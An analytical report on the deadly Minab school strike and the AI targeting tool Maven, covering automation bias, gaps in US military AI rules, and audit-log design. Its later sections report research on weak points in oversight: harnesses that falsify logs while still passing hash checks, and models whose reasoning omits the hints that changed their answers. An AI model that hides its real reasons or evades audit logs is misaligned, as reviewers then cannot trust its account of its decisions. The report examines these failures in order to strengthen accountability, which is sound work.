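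The account of the analyst's note comes from anonymous sources. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the note never reached commanders because the tool had no connection to the official database for developing targets. The note's contents are less clear. The article describes remarks about changes at the site, which may not have included a warning that children were studying there. The fault also predates Maven. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, and that in the mid-2010s some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

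The Free Press Journal repeats a finding by The New York Times that officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Seven years before the strike was early 2019, but the commercial image from 2018 already shows the pitch and the painted walls. Perhaps the planners' imagery was older than reported, or perhaps it did show the changes and nobody recognised them. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem, while the second required someone to examine the existing imagery more carefully.

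### The warnings and what people expected of Maven

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the target-development system had flagged the database entries for some Iranian sites because the intelligence was years out of date and needed another check. The sources said senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the story, adds that a flagged site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

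Analysts had been updating the entries but had not finished when the war began. Aydogan reported in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) that they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites for later. This order is sensible for finding missile launchers, which move, but poor for protecting civilians, because a building with a ten-year-old entry may now have a different use.

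The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a different failure, in which some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why people expected this. They may have assumed that software which combines 150 sources also compares them, but such software can show a database entry and a photograph on the same screen without checking whether they agree.

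This was an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert. The staff at Central Command may have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that the intelligence was current. Their position was worse in one way, because Skitka's aid was designed to give alerts and sometimes failed, whereas, according to Palantir, nobody had assigned this check to Maven.

People could have been waiting for a warning that the system had already given if the warnings stayed in the target-development system and anyone working in Maven saw an ordinary entry. Or the senior officers who approved the list may have seen the warnings, while the staff who prepared it did not. The published accounts don't show whether either happened, or whether a commander read the warning on the Minab entry and overrode it, or waived the warnings for a whole batch of targets at once. Investigators could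 find out from the computer logs, which they reportedly examined.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. An officer about to approve a target will be looking at the screen rather than the contract, so a supplier can meet its contract while its users wrongly believe they have a safeguard.

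According to officials, people had labeled the site a military facility years earlier and failed to correct the error. Maven took in that label and recommended the site for the first day, so "AI chose a school" is not an accurate summary of their account. Maven probably sped up the process, put a wrong entry on a ranked list, and led some users to think the entry had been checked.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures for how many bad entries they miss or how many good ones they wrongly flag.

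Such a check could also do harm if people stopped making their own. In an invented example, a list contains ten bad entries and human reviewers catch six, missing four. If the reviewers stopped checking, software that catches only five would leave five bad entries, one more than before. Software that catches eight would leave two if the reviewers stopped, or 0.8 on average if they kept checking and still caught 60% of the bad entries the software missed. The military would need to know the real catch rates before it told staff to rely on the new functions.

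### An investigation without a published report

By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to create the target coordinates, people briefed on the findings told The New York Times (2026). A formal investigation followed and included interviews with those involved, from planners to launch crews, according to Michigan Public (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the formal investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to run it.

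The general, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April. It then went for review to Central Command, which had carried out the strike and kept control of the result. One source told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although that information might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

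Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the third phase of the standard post-strike assessment for Minab. Analysts first establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. In the third phase, usually led by the DIA, they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The sources called its omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review. That argument has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But one source said the review could have run alongside the investigation and served as evidence, without deciding who was at fault.

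The report was still unpublished in mid-October 2026. Officials had said for months that it was nearly complete, but the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have told some staff that they plan to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though there is no final decision. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. If the bill becomes law with that wording, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft also calls for the report's release.

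In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike on the school and another US attack that day amounted to war crimes. It concluded that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's files.

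The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians", which addresses deliberate killing but not a failure to check. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

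It is well established that a missile strike destroyed a working school that was visibly separate from the base. The US was very probably responsible, given the reported preliminary finding, though its government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The explanations for the error are less certain. CNN cited three sources for its report of ignored warnings, and Bloomberg cited officials from the investigation for its report of reliance on Maven. Some of these sources may be the same people, and they may have their own reasons to blame commanders, software or staff cuts. Many other outlets repeated these stories, which does not confirm them. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether AI had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued.

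### Where the error could have been caught

The best opportunity to correct the entry came in 2019, when there was no deadline. If the analyst's tool had sent the note to the targeting database, everyone who later opened the entry could have seen that a colleague doubted it, though someone would still have had to act. Several people reviewed the building in the following years without correcting the entry, and it isn't clear what they looked at. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. Such procedures matter because linking two databases will not help much if nobody is required to respond to the notes.

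If CNN's sources are right, the system already had a warning about the age of its data, but the warning may have been too common to be useful. If half of a 1,000-target list carries the same warning, a commander cannot tell from it which of the 500 entries is actually a school. A recent photograph would have made the warning harder to dismiss. The maze experiments suggest that people are more likely to check an answer when checking is quick, and looking at a satellite image of dozens of people in a yard takes little time. The image might not have proved that the building was a school, but it would have given an analyst good reason to stop and find out.

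An explanation of Maven's recommendation could easily have made matters worse. Suppose the software had displayed its reasons: the site was an IRGC naval facility, and the IRGC navy was a priority. An officer might have found this convincing, because it would have accurately described why the software recommended the site, even though it was wrong about the building. A useful explanation would also have included where the site's label came from, when somebody last confirmed it and whether any newer information contradicted it.

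Another missed opportunity was a review by civilian-harm staff, whose work includes mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and proposing less dangerous ways to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such teams among the improvements US forces had made in recent years, along with the use of several intelligence sources. But Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The team's review was routine but not compulsory, and officials said that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them.

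Assuming ten minutes per target, one person would need 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, or about three weeks of eight-hour days. Ten people could do it in 17 hours. The officials were unsure whether the review would have raised doubts about the school, but it would have put the site in front of people whose job was to look for civilians. According to the investigators, the rest of the staff remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility.

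More time alone would probably not have been enough, since the entry had already been wrong for years, but it would have helped if analysts had used it to look at recent images of the fixed sites. If 500 entries were old and each needed five minutes with a new image, ten analysts could have finished in a little over four hours. A proper check against several sources might take an hour per site, or 50 hours for the same ten people, which is still short compared with the years the entry went uncorrected.

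Delay was also much less dangerous than in air defence. A Patriot crew that waits may die, whereas a naval building will still be there the next day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so postponing the whole attack might have lost them a real military advantage. Postponing the strike on one unverified building would have removed about a thousandth of the first day's targets. In the Bloomberg investigation, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, drew a similar distinction between an emergency and a rush to hit targets that staff have planned in advance.

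Final human approval was the weakest of these safeguards, because the commander had the same entry as everybody else. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In the Minab case, another approval would have helped only if the person giving it had the authority to hold the target back and had seen the warning, the 2019 note or a recent picture.

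## Rules that require explanation and records

US policy relies heavily on human approval, which did little to protect the school at Minab. Most of the detailed rules on military AI apply to weapons. The rules that also cover software that proposes targets are mostly broad principles, and they deal more with how developers build a system than with what an officer saw before approving a strike.

### The Pentagon's principles and Directive 3000.09

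In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, reprints them. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

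This rule is mainly about design. A team could document its training data perfectly and still keep no record of which targets the software recommended or what officers did about them. The principles apply to all the department's AI, including decision support, but they are internal policy, which a Secretary can change without asking Congress.

Directive 3000.09 is more detailed but covers only weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

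The directive also requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon need not explain each recommendation to the officer at the console. "Relevant personnel" could mean test engineers.

The directive requires the operator interface to be readily understandable to trained people, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot display in 2003 could arguably have met all these requirements even though it showed its crew a missile that did not exist.

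After a weapon's first operational tests, the department must collect data to check that later changes have not weakened its safety features. This data might help an investigator, but the directive does not require a log of what the operator saw and did.

Congressional drafts from mid-2026 still treated the directive as current policy, and its text makes the 2020 principles binding on AI in weapons. But neither the directive nor the principles are protected by statute. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. A presidential memorandum in June called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars, but made no office responsible for it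 and directed no funding to it.

### Where decision support falls outside

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it therefore doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action.

That seems right for a separate headquarters platform such as Maven, but too broad for all decision support. Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons include those that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or prioritise targets already selected. The directive therefore probably covers software in a ship's air-defence system that ranks aircraft, but not headquarters software that ranks buildings, although the latter may influence more attacks.

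A lawyer could argue that rules for weapon systems also cover decision-support software, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts equipment related to a weapon as part of the weapon system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House of Representatives' drafters named such software separately in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. They evidently did not want to rely on the dictionary definition.

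### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 is law, but its main AI provisions do little to document individual decisions. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare says the section also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis.

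The directive allows a waiver of its senior reviews of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Targeting software outside the directive needs no such waiver, so using it would not trigger a report.

The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses and guidelines for buying future ones, according to LawAI. The department could use the framework to test whether a model's explanations are accurate, but the test results would not show an investigator what the model later recommended.

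The proposals for 2027 come much closer to addressing the problem. The table compares the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026) with the Senate committee's version, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| | House text | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
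| Systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AI meant to support, recommend or materially influence decisions about force | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Records | "Appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Human control | Requirements for operator intervention and override | Supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe for manual control |
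| Failures | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The House text would settle the argument about coverage by expressly including software for operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. But it lets the Secretary of Defense decide which audit requirements are "appropriate". The eight elements that the new policy must contain do not include explanation, so a system could keep an excellent log without giving the officer any reasons for its recommendations.

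The committee's summary of the section describes requirements for "rapid revalidation", which suggests retesting a system after it changes. The bill instead calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after such changes. The bill separately requires testing, but a system can still reach users quickly without anyone repeating the relevant tests.

A companion section sets a goal of putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It also requires a registry of each model's versions and performance. The registry would help an investigator establish which version was in use on a given day, though the section excludes platforms that serve a single programme or mission.

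The Senate committee's wording on records is more specific, but "logic" is hard to apply to a learned model. With a neural network, unlike the Navy's rule-based threat algorithm, the department might save the input, the model version and the score but be unable to show why the model gave that score. Records of the software's data and logic might also omit what was on the officer's screen, as the Aegis tapes from the Vincennes did.

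The repository of near misses could be useful because records of mistaken attacks leave out the errors that officers catch. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and officers reject 45 of the wrong ones. Records of mistaken attacks alone would reveal at most five errors. Adding the rejected recommendations would show that the software was wrong 5% of the time and that officers caught 90% of its errors.

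The Senate text would also put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that the systems work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law in mid-November 2026. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the decision-support provision in the bill the committee approved in June. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed a week earlier to agree to begin debate on its own version.

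Committee staff began negotiating a compromise in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no floor votes before December. If the House provision became law that month, the Secretary would have until December 2027 to write the new policy, and existing operations could continue in the meantime.

### NATO, Britain, the EU and the UN

International texts reach decision support more often than Directive 3000.09 does, but most of them do not bind governments legally.

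| Text | What it requires on explanation or records | Does it bind? | Does it reach military decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Under "explainability and traceability", AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for review and validation | As a political commitment by the allies | Yes |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Puts into practice the principle that relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs | As internal policy for the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
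| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit, and training to reduce automation bias | No, states endorse it voluntarily | Yes, by name |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | Yes, as EU law | No, if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security use |
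| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | No specific records, but it affirms that international law applies throughout the life of military AI | No | Yes, as part of military AI |

The British wording goes further than the American in covering a system's outputs. An officer who understands in general how a model works may still not know why it ranked a particular building first. But the British principle calls only for "appropriate" understanding, which might mean a minute's reading in one headquarters and a full review of the evidence in another.

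The United States launched the Political Declaration, whose auditing clause closely follows the Pentagon's traceability principle. The clause therefore has the same limitation: a state can make its development methods auditable without recording individual decisions.

The declaration's clause on automation bias calls for training. In Skitka's flight experiments, training reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). Training would therefore be a poor substitute for a visible warning that a target's data is old.

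The EU AI Act is the most specific of these texts about logs, and its article on human oversight mentions automation bias. The Act excludes military use, so a company that sold similar software to a police force and an army could owe the police safeguards that it did not owe the army. If the army's software later went into civilian use, the exclusion would not cover that use.

Separate UN talks in Geneva have concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons. The drafts discussed in 2025 described these as weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. Software that recommends a target to an officer does not fit that description.

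### How the law judges a commander

A mistaken attack is not automatically unlawful under international humanitarian law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions.

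In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The pursuit never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because, on the facts as they appeared to him, he could honestly have judged it necessary.

In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Under this test, often called the reasonable-commander standard, an attacker's honest belief is not always enough.

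A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the decision was reasonable given the information the commander had, and whether the people involved made a reasonable effort to get better information. The two judgments can differ. The captain of the Vincennes, for example, may have decided reasonably based on the reports he received, but a reviewer would also need to know whether he or his adviser had time to check the aircraft's altitude on a console.

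Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical strike in which new intelligence shows that the target is preparing to move. The software offers a second plan using a weapon that is already within reach but has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of harm to civilians.

A file containing only the latest estimate of civilian deaths would not show which estimate the commander had seen before approving a strike. Suppose the first estimate was two deaths, the second was nine, and the commander approved the strike at 14:05. If the second estimate appeared at 14:04, the commander accepted a risk to nine people. If it appeared at 14:06, the commander had seen only the first, and the question is whether anyone could still have stopped the attack.

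The reviewer would also need to know what information the commander could have checked but didn't, and how long checking it would have taken. Ignoring a recent photograph that the commander could have opened with one click is harder to defend than failing to order a new reconnaissance flight while under fire. If a warning existed only in a database the commander could not open, as the analyst's 2019 note on Minab reportedly did, the reviewer should look at the planners and the people who ran the databases.

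Such records can protect commanders as well as incriminate them. After a disaster, one warning out of 500 on a screen can look as if it had been the only one. A copy of the screen would help a reviewer resist this hindsight bias.

### Does decision support need new rules?

The simplest argument for new rules is that Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, and the texts largely support this argument. The 2020 principles cover targeting software, but only the directive turns such principles into required tests, interfaces and reviews. The House proposal shows that a fairly short amendment could close this gap.

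Supporters also argue that human approval may be nominal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The directive makes this concern more serious because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review on the basis that an operator selects the targets, but does not specify how much thought selection requires. An officer who approves the first item on a list after a few seconds has formally selected it. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition.

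Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI proposed the target. They want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the Pentagon to keep logs and language models' readable reasoning. They also call for mandatory legal reviews of decision-support systems.

Naming one person would make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else had checked, but it could also put the blame on an officer who had no way to see the error. The proposal about reasoning helps only if the reasoning is faithful. The memo separately calls for faithful reasoning, and for suppliers to declare where they cannot interpret their models, but it doesn't explain how a buyer would verify that the reasoning is faithful.

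Opponents can reply that targeting law already applies. A commander must verify a target and weigh civilian harm whether the recommendation comes from Maven or from an officer using a paper map. This is a good answer to the claim that AI targeting happens in a legal vacuum, but not to the complaint about records. Article 57 does not specify what software must save, and without a record it may be impossible to tell whether the commander complied.

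Delay is a stronger objection, particularly to reviewing every target at each stage. If 1,000 targets pass through six stages and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours, or 50 hours for each member of a 20-person team. That might be acceptable for fixed buildings in a campaign planned weeks ahead. But if the targets are missile launchers that move every hour, many would be gone before their reviews were finished.

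A computer can automatically record what was on the screen and when, without making the officer wait, so speed is a much weaker reason to oppose a log than to oppose another signature. Logs still require storage and money, and they are useful only if somebody reads them. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

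None of the US texts requires public access. The directive calls for systems that relevant personnel can audit, and the House bill would have the Pentagon report to the congressional defence committees, which already handle classified material. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, because a log of a targeting system could reveal intelligence sources, and an enemy who stole it could learn which signs the software looks for.

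Secrecy can also mean that only the organisation that carried out an attack is allowed to see the log. In the Minab case, Central Command reportedly kept control of the investigation into its own strike. Neither "auditable by relevant personnel" nor the House bill's "appropriate requirements for auditability" would guarantee that anyone outside the command could see the log.

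## What an audit record must contain and how it changes the design

The rules require auditable systems but mostly let developers decide what the log contains. Software already records a great deal, usually in separate logs. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) examines more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and finds none that combines the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links to other systems and the human's part in a single record. The paper proposes its own format that does. An investigator with four separate logs may have to guess which version of a database entry was on the officer's screen.

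### The fields, with one invented case

Suppose a headquarters uses software to find ammunition depots. One model scores drone images, a language model scores intelligence reports, and the target database supplies a label. Each gives a value from 0 to 1, and a written formula combines them:

score = 0.4 × image + 0.2 × report + 0.4 × database

The software recommends any building that scores at least 0.70. At 14:02 it recommends Warehouse 14, and a missile hits the building at 14:40.

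| Field | Entry for Warehouse 14 |
|---|---|
| Source and age of each input | Drone image, 5 hours old; informant's report, 2 days old; database label "depot", entered 6 years ago and never rechecked |
| Model and settings | Version numbers of both models, the formula and the database; random seed; hardware |
| Output and confidence | "Ammunition depot", 0.80 (image 0.70, report 0.60, database 1.00) |
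| Alternatives considered | Wait 3 hours for a new image; attack the access road; 41 other buildings, with their scores |
| Screen as shown | The label, the score, the drone image and the words "3 sources agree"; the ages were on a second tab |
| Viewing time | 14:02:10 to 14:02:58; second tab never opened |
| Human action and reason | A major approves the attack: "Matches report" |
| Later corrections | 17:30, ground report that families had sheltered there for a week; 18:05, an analyst changes the label |

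The first field needs several dates for each input, because somebody can load an image long after a drone took it. It also needs links between records. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed recording the whole chain of inputs and effects around a decision, and Welder's Arc, a military prototype for space operations, does something similar. *Data and Decision Traceability for the Welder's Arc* (2025) explains that each message between the prototype's algorithms carries a unique number, the numbers of the messages it came from, and the name of the algorithm that produced it. A reviewer can follow these numbers back from a newly detected object to the break-up that created it. Such links could also have attached the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site to the target's entry.

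Designers often leave the alternatives out of the record. *Brain API* (2026) compared its own decision record with an ordinary log that holds one proposal and one verdict. The ordinary log had enough information to answer two of six questions an auditor might ask, and the fuller record had enough for all six. The developers chose the questions, so the perfect score means little, but an ordinary log does omit information an auditor needs. A log that contains only "Warehouse 14, approved" would not show that the major could have waited three hours.

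An approval should also name exactly what the officer approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an AI agent emails a document to a journalist. The chat window's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server that issues permissions has no approval naming that recipient and attachment. For a strike, the approval would have to name the building, the aim point, the weapon and the version of the casualty estimate. If a planner later chose a larger bomb, the old approval would no longer cover the attack.

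### What an investigator could and could not establish

From the record for Warehouse 14, the investigator could establish that the major's screen showed three sources in agreement but not their ages, and that waiting was an option. The investigator could also recompute the score without the database label by dividing the remaining 0.40 points by the remaining weight of 0.6. The result is 0.67, below the threshold, so the software would not have recommended the building without the six-year-old label.

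The investigator could not tell whether the label influenced the major, who might have relied on the drone image, a phone call, or work he had done on the same building the day before. "Matches report" might be his real reason or just the quickest thing to type. The record also can't show whether 0.80 was a fair figure, because checking that requires hundreds of cases with known answers.

Zhao's method requires people to state a claim precisely before anyone opens the log. The claim must name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. Take the claim that officers opened the source dates for every target approved in March. The unopened tab for Warehouse 14 contradicts it. To support it, an auditor would need evidence that the log covers every target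 and that officers opened the tab each time. No such record could settle a claim that the major exercised good judgement. Zhao notes that even a complete set of records cannot show what an approver understood.

Viewing time can also show that an officer didn't study the evidence, but not that he did. If the image and the report take at least three minutes to study, the major could not have studied them in a 48-second viewing. Even a ten-minute viewing would not prove that he had, because the clock keeps running while an officer answers the phone. If a commander judged officers by their viewing times, they would soon start leaving files open to lengthen those times.

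### Tamper-evident logs

After a disaster, somebody may want those 48 seconds to become eight minutes. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable by using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash of the one before:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

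*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes checking such a chain with a program that recomputes every hash in order and reports the first that does not match. If someone altered the major's viewing time, that entry's hash would no longer match its contents. The method is decades old, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents.

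The hash chain has two weaknesses that matter when investigating a powerful organisation. Somebody who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recompute every later hash, so *aiAuthZ* (2026) has operators copy the latest hash to storage outside the system as a checkpoint. Deleting the most recent entries is also easy to miss, because a chain with its end cut off still passes the check, as *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges of its own log. An inspector outside the command could hold the checkpoints and use them to detect both kinds of change to any entry the last checkpoint covers.

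Neither measure helps if the entry was false when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with programs that run AI agents and log the agents' actions. They made one program omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

Careful reading didn't reliably reveal altered records either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. A second log worked better. It was written outside the program and recorded everything that passed between the program and the model it used. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations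 in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 84 genuine records.

These were software-repair tasks, and a military network is messier. But a headquarters already has other systems that could keep a second log. If the network that carries strike orders logged 52 orders and the targeting software logged 50 approvals, an investigator would know to look for the other two. The comparison works only if the people who run the targeting software cannot edit both logs.

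### Replaying a recommendation

To replay a recommendation, an investigator feeds the saved inputs into the saved version of the software and compares the result with the recorded one. A match is evidence that the record is accurate. The investigator can then change one input at a time to find out which ones affected the recommendation.

Random sampling can prevent a replay from reproducing the original advice. Language models often pick each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. Suppose a planning assistant would recommend a strike in 60% of runs and waiting in 40%. If the recorded advice was to strike, a single replay has a 40% chance of giving the opposite answer, even if nobody has tampered with anything. A hundred replays would reveal that the recommendations were nearly evenly split, which the officer could not have known from seeing one confident answer.

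Saving the random seed or setting the model to always pick the most probable word removes this source of variation, but small differences remain because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three significant figures would get 1,000 if it added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because each 4 would be lost in rounding, but 1,010 if it added the two 4s first. Servers process several users' requests together, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the grouping can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

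*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and number of requests processed together. Results were almost perfectly repeatable when the computer stored numbers with 32 bits, and much less so with one of the common 16-bit formats. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialised software that produces identical outputs however the server groups requests. A military buyer could require 32-bit storage or software of this kind, though that would make the system slower or take more engineering work. The buyer should still save the original output, so that an investigation never depends on regenerating it.

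Changing data is the more common problem. If the software looks up Warehouse 14 in a live database, a replay after 18:05 retrieves the corrected label. The score falls to 0.40, and an investigator might conclude that the software never recommended the building. The record must therefore keep a copy of each input or point to a dated version that nobody can overwrite.

A supplier may also retire the model, and *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) notes that this can make results unrepeatable. The paper also found that, as of July 2026, only one of four leading laboratories still let outside users see the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Without them, the "confidence" field may hold only a percentage that the model wrote as part of its answer. An armed force's contract could require access to the probabilities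 and to old versions of the model.

### Why a written rationale is not a record of cause

Suppose the software had also displayed this explanation: "Vehicle activity and a recent informant report indicate an ammunition depot." Both facts are in the inputs and the explanation sounds reasonable, but it leaves out the old label, without which the software would not have recommended the building.

A language model writes a rationale the same way it writes anything else, by generating words that are likely to follow the text so far. A rationale written after the recommendation cannot have caused it. Reasoning written beforehand can affect the recommendation, but so can parts of the input that the reasoning never mentions.

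Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often this happens in 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first normally and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in all. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third put it in a tag marked as the answer key. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a text hint appeared to work because the model switched to the hinted answer, and had another AI model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

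On average, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, so about three in ten left out what had probably changed the answer. The best model acknowledged the hint 89.9% of the time and the worst 39.7%, and size did not explain the difference. The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | Share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
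| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer-key tag | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

An old database label is a little like the first and third of these, because it gives the model an answer already on file.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. Judging the same cases a different way gave an average of 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while Yanda Chen and others, whose 2025 design he adapted, had found 39%. The difference may be partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Chen's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%. These figures come from older models answering exam questions, so they are not error rates for a targeting system, but they show that omission is common enough for an investigator to expect it.

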